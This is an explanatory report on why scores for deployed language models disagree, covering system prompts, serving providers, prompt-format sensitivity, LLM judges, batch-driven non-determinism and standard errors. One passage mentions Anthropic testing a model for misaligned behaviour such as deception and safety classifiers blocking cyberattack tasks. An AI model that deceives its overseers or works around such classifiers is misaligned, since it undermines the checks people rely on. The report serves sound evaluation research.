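# Evaluating and monitoring deployed large language models: why measurements disagree and what shared practice would require

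## What exactly is tested when someone evaluates a deployed language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on such models. Developers, government institutes, academic groups and business customers test the models to find out what they can do, how often they go wrong and whether they are safe for people to use. The result is usually a score reported under a model's name, such as the percentage of a set of science questions it answered correctly. Two careful evaluators can publish different scores under the same name without either having made a mistake, because the name specifies only a small part of what produces the score.

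### How a model produces text

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. A program uses the weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a given text. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each pick affects the probabilities for the next, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

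A setting called temperature governs how adventurous the picking is. The weights give each candidate token *i* a raw score *z_i*, and the software turns raw scores into probabilities like this, with *T* as the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidates have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the top candidate's probability rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. At zero, the software always picks the top candidate, which should make answers repeatable, but in practice they can still vary.

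Many current models also generate lengthy reasoning before they answer. OpenAI calls the tokens used for this reasoning tokens, and its documentation describes a reasoning effort setting that controls how much reasoning the model does, on a scale that can run from "none" to "max". The available levels and the default vary by model. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to "medium", and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Reasoning tokens are hidden but count towards any length limit, so a tight limit can cut the response off before any visible text appears, and the evaluator may record this as a wrong answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. Its reasoning models also generally do not let the caller set the temperature, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

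### The weights, the system and the system in use

A language model's weights can't respond to users on their own. To offer a product, a company adds standing instructions, tools such as web search, filters, settings and the servers that run it all. The model and these additions together form a deployed system, and users interact only with this system.

The standing instructions are the system prompt, text that a developer places before the user's message. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps. Its *System prompts* explains that the company revises this text periodically and that the revisions do not apply to its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used in other chats. The programmer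 Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the page for Claude Haiku 4.5 has a prompt from October 2025 and an updated one from January 2026. Tests of Haiku 4.5 in the app before that update, in the app after it, and through the API are therefore tests of three different systems.

A serving provider is the company whose computers run the weights, and a model with freely downloadable weights may have a dozen of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and publishes the scores, sent the same questions to several open models through different providers and kept everything else constant. Its *why benchmarking is hard* reports that scores differed by provider for every model. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and some enforced lower length limits than they advertised. In one case, the effort setting was lost between an intermediary,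 OpenRouter, and Amazon's servers, so gpt-oss-120B performed identically at all three effort levels. An evaluator who published a "high effort" score from that route would have mislabelled it.

The same weights can be deployed as different systems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Safeguards can also change which model answers. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it described classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. If they flagged a request in certain fields, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the answer, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions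 on average, but Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a chemistry test of "Fable 5" that month would have been largely a test of Opus 4.8.

Users are the remaining influence on the output, because whatever they type becomes part of the text that the model continues. Their wording, the files they attach and how they respond to a poor first answer all affect what the model produces. A hospital that buys an assistant for its nurses wants to know how it performs when nurses use it. An evaluator who sends the assistant prepared questions learns about the system, but has to argue separately that the results apply on the ward.

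### One question on its way to a score

GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each, is among the simplest language-model tests. Even so, running it requires an evaluation protocol, meaning the full procedure from choosing the questions to computing the final average, and evaluators can disagree about nearly every step.

The questions, or items, are the same for everyone here, but that is not always the case. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because it had trouble with the computing environments that the other 23 needed.

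Next, the evaluator puts the question into a prompt. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different prompt for the same question.

| Library | Wording around the question | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Request for the correct answer, ending in an invitation to think step by step | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
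| OpenAI's simple-evals | Instruction to think step by step and to finish with a line in a set format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Question first, then a request for the letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Instruction to finish with a line in a set format | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tested one model with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions the spread could be due to chance. Scores can be much more sensitive to these settings for older models and on longer tasks.

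To call the model, the evaluator then chooses a provider, an effort level, a length limit and the exact interface. The developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the industry's standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If the model has to act as well as answer, the evaluator also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

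A model usually answers a GPQA-Diamond question with a paragraph or more, from which the evaluator must extract a letter. Most implementations search the text for a fixed pattern. A pattern that matches only "Answer: C" will miss a response that ends "so the third option is right", so evaluators must also decide whether to count a missing letter as an error or try again. Epoch AI uses two rules for failed requests. When comparing providers, it retried them up to three times and then marked them wrong, but for its public results it ordinarily makes sure that none remain.

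The main attraction of multiple choice is that a letter is trivial to grade. Free text is harder because one correct idea has many phrasings, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. Evaluators can avoid it by restricting the possible answers, pay experts to read the responses, or use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Human readers are slow and expensive and make mistakes, and LLM judges have known flaws. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, while 17% used an LLM judge.

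Evaluators must also choose how to combine results into a score. Suppose a model attempts one multiple-choice question five times, giving the right answer twice and the same wrong answer three times. Averaging over attempts gives a score of 0.4, a majority vote gives 0, and pass@k, which credits the model if any of *k* attempts succeeds, gives 1. Scores also depend on how evaluators average across questions. MMLU, an older knowledge test, covers 57 subjects of unequal size, and Biderman and colleagues note that its score shifts by several points depending on whether the evaluator averages over all questions or first within each subject. With two subjects, one of 100 questions at 90% and one of 1,000 questions at 60%, the first method gives 63% and the second 75%.

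### What a model name fixes

Collecting these choices gives an expression for the reported score:

score = F(weights, system prompt, settings, serving software, items, prompt format, grader, user)

A model name specifies at most the weights. The name Fable 5 did not always specify even those, and a provider of an open model may run a compressed copy, with the weights stored at lower precision. A benchmark's name usually specifies the test items but not the prompt format, as the four libraries show. Nobody specifies the user, and most tests use a script instead. In tau-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score.

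A difference between two published scores is therefore evidence about two models only if the other seven inputs match, or if someone has checked that the mismatches are too small to matter. Making them match is hard because identical treatment can be unfair. Biderman and colleagues tested five older models with two prompt styles and found that the better style varied by model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, sensibly recommends grading all models by the same rules, but deciding how strictly to standardise prompts and settings according to what the evaluation is for.

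### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do under favourable conditions. In these, evaluators adjust prompts and settings to bring out the ability being tested, a practice called elicitation. For its combined capability index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across effort levels and providers. Other evaluations measure behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do without elicitation, such as how often it invents a source or refuses a harmless request. The International Network calls these propensity evaluations.

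A model's average and maximum scores can differ widely. Bean and colleagues cite work by Phuong and colleagues, who repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the model was unlikely to produce, so it could complete the tasks but would seldom have done so. If a model succeeds once in fifty attempts, a customer who asks once will almost certainly get a failed answer, but an attacker can keep retrying and checking the results until one works. Neither the average nor the maximum is the true score, and readers can easily misinterpret a report that doesn't say which one it gives.

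The distinction also affects whether an evaluator can apply results from one system to another. Anthropic ran its automated check for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, on Mythos 5 and reasoned that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. That is plausible, partly because Opus 4.8, which took over some of Fable 5's requests, had scored about as well. The same reasoning would have failed for cyberattacks, because the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the test tasks, regardless of what the underlying model could do.

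### Testing before release and measuring afterwards

Pre-release evaluation tests a model or an update before it reaches users. The evaluator controls the inputs, can repeat the test and can still stop the launch. But in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that a laboratory test cannot account for the variety of real interactions, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on another occasion.

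Post-deployment monitoring is any repeated measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Examples include rerunning a fixed test every week, sampling real conversations and collecting incident reports. NIST's six categories of monitoring range from whether the system still works as intended to its effects on society. Monitoring covers inputs that laboratory evaluators have to guess at, above all the users, but the evaluator no longer controls those inputs. If complaints double in a month, the company may have changed the system prompt, or a new group of customers may be asking harder questions.

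### Whether the score means what its label suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. A test with low construct validity can give repeatable scores that are still misleading. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A flaw in any of the three can weaken validity. They give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger ones. A reader who takes the score to mean "good at mathematics" is therefore assuming an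 ability that the questions hardly test.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds under the conditions of real use. The International Network gives the example of a customer service assistant, which should be tested with prompts, a style of interaction and task difficulty that resemble those of real customer conversations. Suppose a shop tests such an assistant on 500 neat, self-contained questions about its returns policy. The test may measure knowledge of the policy very well, but customers write half a sentence, leave out the order number and change their minds in the third message. Another 500 neat questions would make the score more precise, but the shop would learn nothing more about how the assistant handles those conversations. The shop would need to test it on requests from its own customers, or a good imitation of them.

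## How far does a score move when only the prompt or the scoring changes?

The shop's assistant can get a different score on the same 500 questions if the evaluator changes how the questions are laid out or how the replies are graded. Prompt sensitivity is the change in an output or score when a prompt's wording or formatting changes but the task stays the same. Published estimates range from less than one percentage point to 76 points, mostly because researchers tested different models and scored the answers differently.

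### Formats and separators

Here is one question in two formats:

```
Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?
Option (A): Oxygen
Option (B): Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? || OPTION [I] - Oxygen || OPTION [II] - Carbon dioxide || ANSWER -
```

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that varies a prompt's capitalization, the punctuation after labels, the spacing between fields and the numbering style, but keeps the words the same. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and recorded the spread, the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The much-quoted 76 points is the largest gap they found, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted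 in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt and after extra training in following instructions.

Changing the prompt format also changed how models ranked. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would win by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a reader who saw only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

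Two years later, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed even less in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They varied the character that separates the few solved examples evaluators often put before a question, trying 30 options that included a comma, a hash sign and a new line. On the knowledge test MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. For OpenAI's GPT-4o it was 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the gap for the open models was only 2 to 10 points.

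Telling the model which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 50% to 64%, so some of the loss probably came from difficulty identifying where one example ended. Su and colleagues also write that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. In their full MMLU results for the three small models, however, Qwen leads with 25 of the separators, Gemma with 5 and Llama with none.

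### How much of the movement comes from the scoring?

For the open models, the main results in both studies come from likelihood scoring. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer as the next piece of text and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than grading a written answer. This takes little compute, but it can record the wrong choice when the model would have started its reply another way. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives 95% probability to "The", as the start of "The gas is carbon dioxide", 2% to "A" and 1% to "B". If the model wrote out its reply, it would probably answer correctly, but likelihood scoring records A, which is wrong.

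Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of rigid scoring creates much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the results first with likelihoods or fixed matching rules, where such rules existed, and then with an LLM judge. The judge received the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer.

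On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates, where 1 means an identical order, also rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Good scoring doesn't always need a judge, though. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, software that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

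A result in Su and colleagues' appendix fits this explanation. They gave a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, some ordinary instruction training, and its MMLU score then stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% for all 30 separators. Llama-3.1-8B, a bigger model from a closely related family, had averaged 40%. Its lower score more likely reflects a poor fit with the test procedure than a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o's 46 points also need caution, because OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities. Su and colleagues instead used a text pattern to extract letters from written replies, after an earlier pattern had failed to read the replies correctly.

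Hua and colleagues' own human check limits their argument, though. Annotators graded 12 replies, one per template, to each of 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 replies got the same verdict on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues count as strong support. On the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA-Diamond, the hard science test, the verdicts were mixed on 48% of questions. An average score can hide such changes because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right. Better scoring therefore explains most of the movement in average scores but much less of the movement in the single answers that users get.

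Whether a formatting failure counts as an artefact also depends on why someone wants the score. Biderman and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on the easier half of ARC. It scored 72.4% when the software compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, but 26.5%, about chance, when the model had to choose a letter. The lower score is misleading for a researcher who wants to know what the model learned about science, but a company whose software reads a letter from each reply would see the same failure in its product.

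### Questions without a right answer

In July 2026, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, published a comparison that helps to test Hua and colleagues' argument, because it converts every reply to a common label before comparing. A "1" and an "A" that refer to the same option count as the same answer. The study covers four model families, three objective tests (MMLU, ARC and a test of cultural knowledge) and three sets of belief-style questions, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. For each question *i*, consistency is the share of prompt versions that received the most common answer:

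C_i = max_y n_i(y) / N_i

Here *n_i(y)* is the number of versions that received answer *y*, and *N_i* is the total number of versions. If eight of ten versions receive the same answer, consistency is 0.8. Average consistency was 0.849 on the objective tests and 0.787 on the belief-style ones, and it differed greatly between types of change.

| What changed in the prompt | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
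|---|---|---|
| Single words replaced by near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Instruction paraphrased | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

The last row deserves little weight. Kamal and colleagues explain how they mapped substituted labels back to the original options, but they do not say clearly that they did the same for reordered options. If they compared only letters, a model that chose the same content every time would look inconsistent, because over four rotations of four options it would give each letter once and score 0.25.

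The other rows partly support Hua and colleagues. When scoring is clean and questions have a definite right answer, paraphrasing affects only about 6% of answers. Changes to layout and labels still affect 13% to 17%, so rigid matching cannot be the whole explanation. Belief-style questions have no reference answer for a judge to match, so better grading can't fix the result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which many of the models' moral preferences reversed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were changed to "(A)" and "(B)". A single prompt is therefore weak evidence for a claim about a model's politics or values.

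Differences between conditions under the same prompt can be more stable than the scores themselves. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can tell which sensory cues in a story should change a belief. For cues that should, four models predicted a change 76.7% of the time, but only 59.2% of the time when an "uncertain" option was added. The extra option slightly alters the task, so this drop is not purely prompt sensitivity. The models also wrongly predicted a change more often for hard decoy cues than for easy ones, and this gap was still 19 points with neutral wording and the extra option.

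### Are reasoning models less sensitive?

Most of the models discussed so far answer without reasoning at length first. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, questions from the American law school admission test using three different prompts. The first contained only a short request and the question, the second told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a prescribed method, and the third allowed only a single letter as the response.

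On 1,037 questions from older tests, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. A formal equivalence test put the differences for both models within 2 percentage points. But both models scored close to the maximum, so their scores had little room to vary, and most questions were easy for them under any wording.

The weaker models are more informative. Alibaba's QwQ-32B stayed between 93.2% and 93.3%. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed within 56.6% to 57.9% and 61.7% to 63.2%, far from the ceiling, although their answers were too noisy for the test to establish equivalence. Small tests can easily mislead. One of these two models ranged from 53% to 70% across the three prompts on the 77 questions of the newest exam, but the swing disappeared on the larger set.

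A plausible explanation is that an instruction to reply with one letter keeps an ordinary model from working through the problem in its reply, while a reasoning model works through it before the visible answer begins. Switching that reasoning off lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5 points on the larger set, far more than any of the prompts did. *ReasonIF* (2025) adds a little support, finding that three reasoning models followed instructions on the form of their reasoning about equally well under two wordings.

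On multiple-choice questions with a definite answer, the reasoning models of 2025 look less sensitive to wording than the models Sclar and colleagues tested. But the evidence covers few prompts, and Ku did not vary separators or layout. Exam results are also weak evidence of how wording affects answers to opinion questions or performance on long tasks with tools.

### When the grader is a language model

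An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so the wording of its grading instructions is part of the evaluation protocol. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better. One prompt addressed the model as an impartial judge. The other asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Each judge compared ten pairs of answers, 20 times per pair under each prompt, and its majority choice counted as the verdict. The verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and answer pair.

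That sample is very small. Five changes out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. This range assumes 20 independent cases, but two judges saw the same ten questions. Yagubyan did not run the original prompt a second time as a control, so random variation between runs may account for some of the changes. The answers were also close by design, with average marks of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The experiment shows that a judge's prompt can decide a near tie, but not how often this happens on a typical benchmark.

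The choice of judge mattered about as much. On the full set of 29 questions, the two judges chose the same answer on 22. GPT-4o-mini chose answer A on 21, which Yagubyan reads as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have preferred its own style.

The judge in Hua and colleagues' experiment had the easier job of comparing a reply with a stored answer, so none of this undermines it. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge changed each model's average by less than 1 point. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, also uses a language model to compare replies with stored answers, and checks its judgements against human labels on 600 replies. Where the judge agreed less with the human labellers, they also tended to agree less with each other. An evaluator can therefore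 rely on a judge to recognise a known answer, but should require much more evidence before trusting it to choose the better of two essays.

### Two scores for Gemini Pro

In December 2023, Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that its Gemini Pro model scored 71.8% on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported 65.22% the same month, also with five examples. The two reports also disagree on whether Gemini Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

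| Who measured, and how | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's report, five examples | 71.8% | 70% |
| Google's report, eight reasoned answers combined | 79.13% | not given |
| Akter and colleagues, five examples | 65.22% | 67.75% |
| Akter and colleagues, one reasoned answer | 62.09% | 70.07% |

Akter and colleagues took the first character of each reply as the answer and marked the question wrong if the letter came later. For reasoned answers, they recorded "C" when they found no letter. They also switched off Gemini's safety filters. With the filters on, the model answered only 28% of MMLU's questions on human sexuality.

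Akter and colleagues reasonably attribute the gap with Google's figure to the prompts, but they did not isolate the cause. The extraction rule or the model version on Google's servers could also have contributed. Neither score is an error. Akter and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and rules, so their table can be used to compare models under that protocol. Google's main comparison put its own model's 79.13%, which came from combining eight answers, beside GPT-3.5's 70%, which came from a plain five-example prompt. Most of that 9-point lead disappears when both models get five examples.

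In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google still took most rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports, and warned that the figures for the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified aren't directly comparable. Independent leaderboards have a similar problem. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines MMLU records for 22 models that appear on both the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, two public collections of results. The Open LLM Leaderboard scores the likelihoods a model assigns to the possible answers, while HELM scores the answer the model writes, so the records alone can't establish that the two measure the same thing.

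### Which prompt should an evaluator report?

An evaluator can use one fixed prompt, average over many prompts, publish the range of scores, or find the best prompt for each model. Each method measures something different, and Su and colleagues' MMLU results for three small models show how much the choice can matter.

| What the evaluator reports | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Question it answers |
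|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed separator (new line) | 52.0% | 52.5% | 54.0% | How do the models compare under this exact protocol? |
| Average over 30 separators | 39.8% | 49.7% | 43.4% | What should a user expect from a separator picked at random from this set? |
| Range over 30 separators | 33.7–52.0% | 40.1–65.0% | 30.8–60.2% | How much could the result depend on the separator? |
| Best separator for each model | 52.0% | 65.0% | 60.2% | What can each model score after someone tunes the prompt? |

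Gemma ranks first when the separator is a new line, but Qwen ranks first on average and with the best separator. The ranges overlap too much to give a clear order.

A fixed prompt is the easiest to reproduce. Biderman and colleagues maintain a widely used evaluation library that supplies a default prompt for each task, and they urge researchers to publish their prompts and code. But developers can train models to suit a fixed prompt's arbitrary details. Biderman and colleagues describe developers who did this with the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separators, which can raise a score without making the model more capable.

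An average score depends on which prompts it includes. In the second row of the table, separating examples with a question mark counts as much as separating them with a new line, though few people would use a question mark. Averaging can also make a model a better grader. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had language models rate research articles under 58 prompts. For most of the models, the mean of an article's 58 ratings tracked the reference scores better than the ratings from any single prompt. Someone who will use only one prompt therefore shouldn't expect the same accuracy. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt.

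Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across prompt formats, and built a tool called FormatSpread to find it cheaply. The tool tests formats on small batches of questions, using half its budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, and concentrates on the most likely candidates. With GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats for under $10 per task on average. The range can only widen as an evaluator tries more formats, so it means little unless the report also gives the number tried.

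Using the best prompt for each model suits questions about capability. Searching for that prompt is a form of elicitation, which has its own rules in official guidance. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator puts the same effort into the search for every model. The evaluator should also choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another, because the best score from 30 attempts is partly due to luck. Luck adds little on MMLU, which has 14,000 questions, but a score on a test as small as GPQA-Diamond can be off by about 3 points by chance.

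A shop about to launch an assistant writes the system prompt itself and will use the same one for every customer, so it should test with that prompt. It has little use for an average over system prompts it will never deploy. The shop does not control how customers phrase their messages, so it also needs an average score over realistic wordings and should check the wordings on which the assistant does worst.

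## Why does the same question get different answers, and when is a difference between scores real?

Even if the shop settles on one system prompt and sends its assistant the same 500 questions twice, some of the answers will probably differ. This is called non-determinism, and it has two sources. The software is usually set to pick tokens at random, and the arithmetic behind the probabilities can also vary slightly between runs. Both can change a score when the system hasn't changed, so evaluators need to estimate how much of a difference between scores could be due to chance.

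### Random picks and seeds

At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random according to its probability. A token with a probability of 67% is therefore passed over about a third of the time. The draws come from a random number generator, which repeats the same series if it starts from the same number, called a seed.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only this deliberate randomness. If the probabilities shift a little, the same draw can select a different token. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draws, but differences in the arithmetic can still change which token is most probable.

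### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

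Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company put out in September 2025, explains why the order changes on a busy server:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because its chips work more efficiently that way. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.
2. Each chip has many small processors, or cores. With a large batch, every core can have a whole sum to itself. With a small batch there may be too few sums to go round, so the software splits each one among several cores and combines the partial totals.
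3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, which slightly shifts the raw scores of the candidate tokens.
4. The same token usually still comes out on top. If two candidates are almost tied, though, the shift can reverse their order.
5. The rest of the answer can then go another way.

A server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user controls only one of those requests, so the same question can get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a chip 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. This suggests that the main problem isn't cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which had been a popular explanation.

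To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company replaced the software's calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

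Answers can also vary for numerical reasons other than batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent one prompt at a time to a model on an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, and still got different answers at a temperature of zero. In one case, a token's raw score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, and another token then had the highest score. The variation disappeared when they switched off one default component of NVIDIA's software. So Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the calculations repeat exactly for a fixed batch doesn't hold for every default set-up.

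Servers also save work by storing calculations for text they have already processed, such as earlier turns of a conversation. Reusing these results can change the order of additions too. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a test of this on 80 multi-step tasks with tools, with requests sent one at a time at a temperature of zero. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched token for token. Switching it on changed the course of 37% of the tasks for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 83% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits each.

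### From different words to different scores

Differences in wording often don't change the score. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so an answer that names either place is correct. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 queries that required it to call a software function, and varied the other requests in the batch. The function call changed in only two cases. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, reusing stored calculations corrected some answers to school mathematics problems and made others wrong, but had no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

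Scores on small tests can vary much more. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at a temperature of zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation in accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9 percentage points on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 1 point on a 500-problem mathematics test.

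With only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, a few changed answers are enough to produce the 9-point swing. The percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses also has a standard deviation of 9 points. Long chains of reasoning give small numerical differences many chances to change the text, so a "deterministic" run of this model was little more repeatable than a fresh random attempt.

Yuan and colleagues almost eliminated the variation by calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, but this doubled the memory and time needed. Qi and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive method that keeps the shape of the calculation fixed for selected requests. Their method ran about twice as fast as an existing option that makes every calculation independent of the batch, but it guarantees identical output only when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same.

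A customer who reaches a model through a company's API usually can't apply any of these fixes or even see the batch size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide first whether they need identical text or stable task performance. An auditor who has to reproduce a particular answer needs identical text, but someone measuring how often an assistant is right can leave the randomness in and average several runs. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments at a temperature of 0.7, averaging 64 runs on the AIME problems reduced the same reasoning model's standard deviation across set-ups to 0.4 points.

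### The standard error of a score

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 84 of 105 test questions correctly, a score of 80%. The standard error estimates how far such a score typically lies from the one the assistant would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For answers marked right or wrong, with *p* as the score and *n* as the number of questions, it is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.80 × 0.20 / 105 ) = 0.039

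The standard error is therefore 3.9 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 72% to 88%. If the shop repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the assistant's true accuracy.

Statisticians already know all this, but evaluators of language models have often left it out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave them the formulas and recommended reporting a standard error beside every score. The formula above assumes that the questions are independent, which Miller shows can be badly wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. Accounting for these groups tripled the standard error in Miller's data, from 0.44 to 1.34.

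Standard errors also leave out variation from anything the evaluator held constant. If the shop used one prompt and one LLM judge, its 3.9 points don't account for how much the score might change with a different prompt or judge. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

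### These questions or all questions like them?

A score on these 105 questions is uncertain because the model may answer the same question differently next time, and because another set of 105 questions might have been easier or harder. Running the same questions again reduces the uncertainty from varying answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The two parts add up. Let *W* be the variance of the results within a question, averaged over all questions, and *B* the variance between the questions' expected scores. With *K* runs of *n* questions:

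SE for these questions = √( W / (nK) )

SE for all questions of the kind = √( (B + W/K) / n )

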